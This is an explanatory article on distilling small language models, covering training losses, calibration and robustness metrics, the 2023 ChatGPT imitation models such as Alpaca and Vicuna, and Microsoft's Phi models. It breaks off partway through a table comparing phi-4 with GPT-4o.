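# Benchmark scores and robustness in small distilled language models

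## What it means for a small model to match a large one

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to give a small, cheap model some of the ability of a large one. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, beat its larger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on two standard tests, GPQA (science questions) and MATH (competition problems). Those results don't show whether such a student also matches its teacher when someone alters a question to cause an error, when the task is unfamiliar, or when a user needs to know how likely an answer is to be right.

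A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers the model uses to compute those probabilities, and their count is the usual measure of its size. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Phi-4 was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through a problem or refuse a request. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen prompts and answers, and often a further stage that raises the probability of answers that people or automatic checks have rated highly.

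A small model has benchmark parity with a larger one when their scores on a standard test are equal or nearly equal. Parity compares only the models' average scores. Two models can each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, yet one may assign lower confidence to its ten wrong answers while the other assigns the same confidence to all 100. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that such models are not interchangeable.

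### Three ways to learn from a larger model

The classical method has the student match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a prompt reads "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1 (the figures are invented). Ordinary training text would supply one word, Canberra. The teacher's figures also carry the information that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne, which is the advantage that Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, see in these "soft targets". If the student currently gives the three cities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its loss (the number that training pushes down) is the cross-entropy between the two sets of figures:

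$$-(0.7 \ln 0.5 + 0.2 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.887$$

Of this, 0.802 is the entropy of the teacher's own distribution, which measures how spread out it is and cannot be removed by changing the student. The other 0.085 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which reaches zero only when the two models' probabilities match. The method requires both models to share a list of tokens. It also requires the teacher's probabilities, which most commercial services do not expose, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026).

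Fine-tuning on sampled text avoids both requirements. The teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the student on the text of those answers alone, as if people had written them. If the teacher answers the question about Australia many times, about seven in ten of those answers in the training set will be Canberra. If it answers once, the set will probably contain only Canberra, with no sign of the teacher's uncertainty.

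Developers can also use the larger model much earlier, by pretraining the student on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues built 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, with about 400 billion tokens in all. They started with passages from web pages, books and code, had a model turn them into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, and then had a model criticise and revise the drafts. They also collected questions from elsewhere and generated several answers to each. They discarded a question if all the answers agreed (too easy) or if the answers had nothing in common (too hard or ambiguous), and otherwise treated the most common answer as correct. They checked synthetic code by running it against tests.

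Text that passes these filters, whether a vote or a test run, can be better than the teacher's first attempt, so a student trained on it could surpass its teacher. Abdin and colleagues say that their methods "go beyond distillation". Phi-4 also learned from a good deal of human-written text and from its own post-training, so a gap between it and GPT-4o, in either direction, is weak evidence about distillation itself.

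### Who writes the text

In off-policy distillation the student learns from text the teacher wrote. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, a study of safety and robustness in 121 models, give its loss as the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text. For one prompt and one answer, token by token, that is

$$L_{\text{off}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

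Here x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer, n is the number of tokens in that answer, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is all the tokens before it. θ is the student's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the student gives a token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token the student gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one it gives 0.99 adds only 0.01. Developers average the loss over all prompts and answers.

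The effect of this loss depends on how many answers the teacher writes for each prompt. Averaged over very many answers, the loss equals the cross-entropy in the Australian example, so the student does best by copying the teacher's whole distribution, including its uncertainty. If there is only one answer per prompt and the student trains on it repeatedly, the loss keeps falling as the student's probability for that exact wording approaches 1. Deniz and colleagues are referring to this second case when they say the loss pushes a student towards extreme confidence. That risk comes more from having too few answers than from the formula itself.

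On-policy distillation reverses the roles: the student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities correct it. The student answers a prompt, both models then assign probabilities to the next token at every position of that answer, and training reduces the difference between them. In the form that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as standard, the loss for one answer is

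$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

This time y is the student's own answer. The letter q stands for the teacher's probabilities, the dot for the whole list of possible next tokens, and v for each token on that list. P and Q are any two distributions over the list. Developers again take an average, over prompts and the answers the student writes.

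On-policy distillation takes this extra trouble because a student in use has to continue from its own output. If it takes a wrong step in a long calculation, it arrives at a half-finished solution that no teacher would have written, and off-policy training has no examples of how to continue from there. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning that a student with a small error rate ε on the teacher's text can, in the worst case, accumulate a total error that grows with ε times the square of the length, so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the error. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also lists reducing compounding errors among the method's benefits. However, the teacher may itself give poor guidance when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

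KL divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. In the Australian example, it is 0.085 from teacher to student ("forward") and 0.092 from student to teacher ("reverse"), the direction used in the on-policy loss above. The difference is small there, but it grows when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose distribution has two equal peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL leads the student to spread its probability over both peaks and the low-probability region between them, while reverse KL leads it to concentrate on one peak and so become more certain than the teacher.

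*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) pairs off-policy distillation with forward KL and on-policy distillation with reverse KL. This pairing is common, but Deniz and colleagues use forward KL for their on-policy loss, and Song and Zheng treat the source of the text and the direction of the divergence as separate choices. Two "on-policy" students may therefore have been trained with different losses, so anyone comparing them should check which loss each used.

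The teacher need not be a bigger model than the student. Zhang and colleagues study methods in which one model acts as both, with a worked solution or other help in the teacher copy's prompt. A better teacher also does not always produce a better student. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which the student's size and the amount of training text were fixed, and stronger teachers helped up to a point and then made the student worse.

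### Robustness, unfamiliar inputs and calibration

Adversarial robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when someone deliberately alters inputs to cause errors. Deniz and colleagues measure it with AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, two collections of language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Researchers have altered the tasks with misleading word swaps, negations and distracting phrases. Deniz and colleagues distinguish this robustness from resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. A model may be good at one and bad at the other, because mislabelling a film review is a different kind of failure from providing a recipe for a weapon.

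An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike a model's training data in topic, style or kind of problem. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what a commercial model's training data contained, so testers have to guess which inputs are out-of-distribution. Deniz and colleagues rewrite sentiment texts in Shakespearean, biblical and other styles and add typing errors. These changes test style, so a good score is no evidence that a model can handle a new kind of problem.

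Evidence from image recognition suggests treating different kinds of robustness separately. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to naturally different photographs. The models in *aiXamine* show a stronger correlation (0.75) between adversarial and out-of-distribution scores, but both tests alter existing sentences and include sentiment tasks, so we would expect some agreement.

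A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). A larger model is not necessarily better calibrated. In the image classifiers that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained, extra depth and width lowered the error rate but made calibration worse.

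A tester can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it gives to its answer, asking it to state a percentage, or looking for hedging and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals can disagree within a single model, so a tester can compare a student with a teacher only by using the same signal for both.

The most common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence, and computes

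$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where B_m is the m-th group, |B_m| is the number of answers in it, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The Brier score does without groups. It is the average squared distance between each answer's confidence c_i and its outcome o_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

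$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. In an invented example, model A gives ten answers. Five have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right; the other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, four answers contribute 0.01 each, one contributes 0.81, two contribute 0.16 each and three contribute 0.36 each. These add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225.

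A hypothetical model B also gets six of the ten right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its ECE is a perfect zero, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than A's. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which a constant confidence gave an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17.

The Brier score behaves differently because it reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. A constant guess would score 0.24, and lower is better. Model A's poor calibration adds 0.025 to that figure, but its ability to separate its answers subtracts 0.04, giving it a score of 0.225. Model B has no calibration penalty but doesn't separate its answers at all, so it scores 0.24.

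ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose A's five doubtful answers had a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.6. With two groups, ECE would be 0.1. With one group, the average confidence would be 0.6, the same as the accuracy, so ECE would be zero. The overconfidence in one half would cancel the underconfidence in the other.

The Brier score can also mislead when a student is compared with a more accurate teacher. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9 scores 0.09, far below B's 0.24, even though its confidence is no better than B's at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends judging a model by its improvement over the constant guess rather than by its raw score. Published reports rarely include enough information for any of these calculations. Sanz-Guerrero and von der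 Wense checked the technical reports or model cards for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores.

### How to measure a drop

Robustness tests usually compare a model's score on the original, "clean" questions with its score on altered or unfamiliar ones. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, allows the difference to be absolute or a percentage, and the choice can change which model appears more robust. A model that falls from 90 to 80 loses more points than one that falls from 60 to 52 (10 versus 8), but a smaller percentage of its original score (about 11% versus 13%).

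| Measure | From 90 to 80 | From 60 to 52 | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 8 | 60-point model |
| Share of the clean score lost | 11.1% | 13.3% | 90-point model |
| Score that remains | 80 | 52 | 90-point model |
| Increase in wrong answers | 100% (10 to 20) | 20% (40 to 48) | 60-point model |

*Too Big to Fool* (2024) argues for measuring a drop relative to the original score. Falls from 80 to 75 and from 60 to 55 are both five points, but the stronger model has lost 6.25% of its original score and the weaker one 8.33%. Relative drops can mislead when they are computed for each question and then averaged. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a score that rises from 0.1 to 0.8, which counts as a drop of minus 700%, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of only 87.5%. One lucky improvement can therefore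 cancel out many losses in the average. The relative drop is also undefined when the original score is zero and the new one is not.

Taori and colleagues take another route and ask what fall one should have expected. They plot clean against shifted accuracy for many ordinary models, fit a curve β, and define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is the clean accuracy of a model f and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test. If ordinary models with a clean score of 90 usually keep 82, the 90-point model in the table is two points below expectation. If ordinary models at 60 usually keep 48, the 60-point model is four points above it. The method needs a large collection of comparison models, which is perhaps why small studies seldom use it.

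The right measure depends on its purpose. A company choosing a model to deploy will care most about the score that remains after the drop. Someone studying whether distillation makes models fragile needs to know how much more the score drops than the clean score predicts. When two models have the same clean score, all the measures in the table, as well as effective robustness, rank them in the same order.

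### What a fair comparison needs

Equal clean scores are the first requirement for a match. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions from six datasets, giving each question in 24 versions with changes such as paraphrases, different worked examples and stray characters. A model counted as consistent on a question only if its answer stayed the same in all 24. Clean performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. A student that scores ten points below its teacher will therefore usually look less stable as well, whether or not distillation contributed.

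The same experiments show that models with similar scores can differ in stability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions per dataset, that gap in consistency is hard to attribute to chance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues regard such cases as modest exceptions to the main trend and suggest that researchers could pay less attention to robustness as a separate matter. The exceptions are important here because the trend cannot explain differences in robustness between a small model and a large one with the same benchmark score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also used mild alterations, and they say the result may not extend to strong attacks.

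A student's clean score must also reflect ability rather than contamination, which is the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. Contamination can raise the score on the original wording alone, and the drop on altered questions then reflects memorization as much as fragility. The best protection is a test written after the training data was collected.

A fair comparison also uses the same prompts and settings for both models. Abdin and colleagues measured a MATH score of 66.3 for Meta's Llama-3.3, while Meta had reported 77. They suspected that their test software's strict answer format lowered the score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models repeatedly on mathematics tests. Changing only the random seed, which controls the chance element in how a model chooses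 tokens, moved scores by 5 to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. One of the tests, the 2024 AIME competition, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds more than three points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests that small.

Token limits, which cap the length of an answer, need particular care with models that write out their reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed every model 32,768 tokens, while Deniz and colleagues allowed 2,048. Setting the same limit for every model is fair only if each has room to finish. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it reaches its answer, and a tester may then wrongly record the unfinished answer as a failure of robustness. The comparison should report how many answers the limit cut off.

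The comparison model should have had the same post-training as the small model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise earlier work in which instruction tuning, and training on human ratings of answers, worsened calibration even as accuracy rose. Deniz and colleagues conclude that above roughly 4 billion parameters, a model's safety profile depends more on its post-training than on its size. If a student was fine-tuned only on reasoning text while its teacher also had months of safety work, that safety work could explain the entire gap in how they handle harmful requests.

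Lastly, the test needs a model of the student's size that was not distilled. Without one, nobody can tell whether a weakness comes from distillation or from small models in general. Deniz and colleagues partly address this by comparing Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with distilled models built on each, which holds size and architecture fixed. But the distilled models have had extra training, and any extra training might have changed them. A stricter control would be a second copy of each original model, given the same amount of extra training on text written by people.

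## The ChatGPT imitation models of 2023

In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. These models were only pretrained, so they often failed to do what a user asked. OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, followed instructions well, and its answers were easy to collect. University groups fine-tuned LLaMA on text that OpenAI's models had written. This off-policy distillation cost very little, and the first results suggested that a small model could come close to ChatGPT.

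### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford project, started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. The team had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model related to ChatGPT, write 52,000 more like them, and then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result. The project cost less than $600. Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. With so few comparisons, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The team also noted that Alpaca made up facts more readily than its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has been Dodoma since 1974.

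LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities, released *Vicuna* (2023) seventeen days later. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They then had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, compare Vicuna with ChatGPT on 80 questions, giving each answer a mark out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS advertised "90% ChatGPT quality" in its announcement, but described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

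The percentage is hard to interpret. LLaMA-13B, without fine-tuning, scored 513 out of 800 on the same questions, so even a poor assistant would have been rated at well over half of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 also scored the answers in pairs, and Vicuna's total was 704 when paired with Alpaca but 638 when paired with ChatGPT. LMSYS acknowledged that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, and that Vicuna was weak at reasoning.

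### The Berkeley experiments

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims by training their own imitation models. Several of the researchers had helped build Koala, another imitation model. Their base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Their main training set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 examples from Discord servers. They varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

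About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, again without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Two identical models that tied on 40% of prompts and split the rest would each score 70%, so the result is what one would expect if the student were as good as ChatGPT.

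The automatic tests gave a very different picture. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and HumanEval (small programming tasks). The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added school mathematics problems from GSM8K and a test of news summaries. On the knowledge, coding and mathematics tests, training on the broad mixture of conversations left accuracy flat or lowered it. The paper shows most of these results only as curves, but it gives exact scores for Natural Questions and the summaries:

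| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | one task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | one task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. For the "one task" rows, the researchers trained a separate model for each test. They trained one on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, and the other on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages.

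On factual questions, imitating ChatGPT on one task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Targeted imitation gave the 13-billion-parameter student 7 of the 11 points that separated LLaMA from ChatGPT, while broad imitation lowered its score by 5. The difference was smaller on summaries, where broad imitation raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 6.6 points and targeted imitation raised it by 7.1. The paper's description of the broad gain as slight therefore seems too harsh.

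These scores don't measure how much factual knowledge the students had. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly, so a model trained on long, chatty answers may lose points for phrasing a correct answer differently. Training on 6,000 question-answer pairs with short answers would correct that habit, but so few pairs can't contain many of the facts in the test. Format therefore probably accounts for part of both the 5-point loss and the 7-point gain. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between conversational training text and the tests.

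### Why raters and tests disagreed

The student models learned ChatGPT's style quickly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, the student did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The student's answers also became more like ChatGPT's in length and word choice. GPT-4 rated 57% of untuned LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 99% of the student's after 20 million tokens.

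Style is easier to learn than facts because almost every training conversation shows it, whereas a given fact may appear once or never. In one of the paper's examples, a question about two machine learning methods, the student's answer has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a numbered list and a closing summary, but its content is wrong. A crowdworker would need to know the subject to notice. The raters also saw no coding prompts, because the researchers thought crowdworkers could not judge them reliably. The ratings therefore could not have exposed a weakness in programming.

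Other experiments support this explanation. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors, especially in the assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although good answers may deserve a more assertive tone.

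Using GPT-4 as the judge does not remove the problem. The Vicuna team's later and more careful study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases where neither declared a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%). But GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 3 when it first worked out its own answer and used that as a reference.

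Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA on 12 datasets and found that GPT-4's preferences correlated strongly (0.96) with the number of distinct tokens in a model's answers. Those preferences could differ widely from a model's ability. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT beat text-davinci-003 in 70.5% of GPT-4's comparisons and solved 27% of GSM8K problems. A model of the same size trained on worked solutions written by people won only 6% of comparisons but solved 40% of the problems.

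Style still affected ratings after the imitation models had gone. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adjusted the site's rankings for length and formatting, and the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading large ones. Length had the largest effect. The adjustment may go too far, since better answers sometimes need to be longer.

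### More data or a better base model

As imitation data increased in the Berkeley experiments, crowdworkers' ratings soon levelled off and accuracy on Natural Questions fell. Using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. This is plausible because LLaMA-13B had already trained on about a trillion tokens, some 6,700 times as many as the largest imitation set contained.

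Zheng and colleagues found a larger benefit from data. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on three sets of ShareGPT conversations and tested the resulting models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of ten.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
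| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 70.0 | 7.94 |

About 3,000 selected conversations were enough to produce the entire gain in the rating GPT-4 gave the model. The MMLU score kept rising with more data and closed about a third of the gap to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues also improved LLaMA-13B by training it on ShareGPT, raising its score from 42.3 to 49.3 on MMLU and from 14.5 to 27.0 on GSM8K. ChatGPT scored 67.9 and 76.0. All three groups found a wide gap between student and teacher, but only the Berkeley group found no benefit from the training. The groups prepared their data and trained their models differently, and nobody has established why the Berkeley result differed.

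The evidence for a better base model is more consistent, though a model can be better for reasons other than size. The smallest model in the Berkeley comparison, GPT-2, was also years older than LLaMA, so its low scores reflect more than its size. Wang and colleagues kept size nearly constant by training four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of data. The models' average scores ranged from 22.2 for OPT, which was pretrained on 180 billion tokens, to 45.7 for LLaMA-2, which was pretrained on 2 trillion.

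Wang and colleagues also provide the control that the Berkeley study lacked, a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on text written by people. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the ShareGPT version scored 61.3 on MMLU and 59.0 on GSM8K, while the human-data version scored 60.4 and 60.0. Training on a model's text therefore did not visibly harm knowledge or mathematics. However, it coincided with a fall from 56.8 to 31.6 on TydiQA, a test of reading in 11 languages, while the human-data version's score rose slightly. Open Assistant, a set of conversations written entirely by people, caused a similar fall in the 13-billion-parameter model, from 43.2 to 33.4. The more likely cause is therefore conversational training text with few examples of the tested skill, whether a person or a model wrote it.

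### Orca and richer explanations

Microsoft researchers reported more encouraging results in June 2023 with Orca, another student built on LLaMA-13B. They argued that earlier imitation models had seen too few examples and too little of the teacher's reasoning, so they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step. They trained Orca on about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and more than doubled Vicuna's score. It remained behind ChatGPT on professional and academic exams, and well behind GPT-4.

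These results count against the strongest reading of the Berkeley paper, that imitation can transfer only style. They are weaker evidence that the explanations raised Orca's score, because Orca also had dozens of times as many examples as Vicuna, a second and stronger teacher, and prompts that looked more like test questions, any of which could have raised it.

Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of explanations. They trained LLaMA-13B on 100,000 worked solutions and, separately, on 100,000 examples from Flan V2, a collection whose answers are mostly short. People wrote both sets. The model trained on worked solutions scored far higher on GSM8K (40.0 against 20.0), about the same on Big-Bench Hard (41.9 against 40.8) and lower on MMLU (44.2 against 50.6). The two sets cover different tasks, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that explanations help most when a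 problem takes several steps. Wang and colleagues concluded that imitation can bring large improvements if the data covers a wide enough range of skills.

The 2024 version of the Berkeley paper is also milder. It says that matching ChatGPT broadly "may require" extremely large imitation datasets, whereas the first version said that it "would require" enormous ones.

### Attacks, confidence and later students

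Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation made the students' text less toxic, and Wang and colleagues measured a fall in toxic responses from 82.6% to 2.5% after training LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT. A student can evidently pick up its teacher's refusals along with its tone. Neither group checked whether those refusals survive a jailbreak, and Gudibande and colleagues did not test adversarial robustness at all.

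The Berkeley group did not measure calibration either. The student sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT but was right less often, which is a warning sign. However, tone is only one signal of confidence, and the group did not compare it with the accuracy of individual answers. They suggested, but did not test, a way that imitation could cause overconfidence. If the teacher states a fact that the student never learned in pretraining, training rewards the student for guessing in a confident voice.

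The imitation models received ratings similar to ChatGPT's but never matched its benchmark scores, so their failures mostly reflect weaker base models. Later student models started from stronger base models and learned from different text. Some, such as DeepSeek's, were trained on long reasoning and copy a style that may itself be useful. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a distilled model that tries an approach, returns to earlier steps and expresses doubt.

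Training on text from a stronger model can still make a small model less accurate. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to have traits such as concern for animal welfare. Either GPT-4.1 or the small model itself rewrote the same training answers. GPT-4.1's versions instilled the traits more strongly, but the small model kept more of its accuracy on GPQA's science questions when it trained on its own versions. Using a stronger teacher did not remove the difference, which suggests that the small model lost accuracy because the text was unfamiliar to it.

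## Microsoft's Phi models on standard and fresh tests

The imitation models learned from a larger model only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining. For its Phi series, which also began in 2023, Microsoft pretrained small models on text chosen for its teaching value or written by a larger model, on the theory that a model learns more per token from a textbook than from an average web page. Some Phi models reached large models' scores on standard tests, which the imitation models never did.

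### How the recipe changed

Phi-1 was a 1.3-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python functions. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, started with 35 billion tokens of public Python code, much of it fragments and configuration code that taught little about programming. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for educational value, trained a simple classifier on the ratings and used it to keep about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A model asked for many exercises tends to repeat itself, so the researchers varied the topics and intended readers of the textbooks and the function names in the exercises.

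The choice of training data had a large effect on scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. A 350-million-parameter model scored 12% after training on unfiltered code, 18% on filtered code and 20% with the textbooks added. The exercises helped most, and fine-tuning on them raised phi-1's score from 29% to 51%. GPT-3.5, which generated the exercises, had a reported score of 47%, or about six fewer tasks than phi-1.

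Phi-1.5 and phi-2, later in 2023, extended the approach from Python to general text. Phi-3 followed in 2024 with a two-stage recipe, which Abdin and colleagues describe as mostly filtered web pages first, then mainly synthetic text with a little strictly filtered web text. For phi-4 they settled on this mixture:

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
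| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Models therefore wrote at least 55% of the tokens in phi-4's pretraining. Abdin and colleagues give two reasons for preferring such text. First, a person's solution to a mathematics problem may begin with the final answer, which a model would have to predict before seeing any of the working, whereas a model's solution usually puts the steps in order. Second, a fact that appears only in web forums may rarely come up in a chat because the two kinds of text look so different, and rewriting it in the style of an assistant makes it easier to retrieve. Human writing still mattered, because small errors in the source passages badly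 damaged the synthetic text made from them, and questions written by people were substantially more useful than those written by models.

Microsoft seems to have moved on from the Phi name since then. In *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, Al-Joundi (2026) announced in November that a new 2.3-billion-parameter model would replace Phi Silica, the 3.8-billion-parameter model built into Windows. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that it has also replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser, and Microsoft describes its quality on everyday web tasks as comparable. The models that Microsoft AI (2026) listed as its latest in October all carry the name MAI, and Microsoft also offers Fara1.5, a family of small models that operate a web browser. There is no sign of a phi-5. Al-Joundi promised a technical report on Aion Instruct, but for now phi-4 is the most recent of these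 models with a detailed public account of how synthetic data affected its scores.

### Phi-4 and its teacher

Abdin and colleagues compared phi-4 with its teacher, GPT-4o, on 13 tests. Phi-4 scored higher on two, GPQA and MATH. The table shows those two tests and the three that Abdin and colleagues call phi-4's weakest. It also includes scores for Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model of the same size.

| Test | What it asks | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o |
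|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage | 75.5 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
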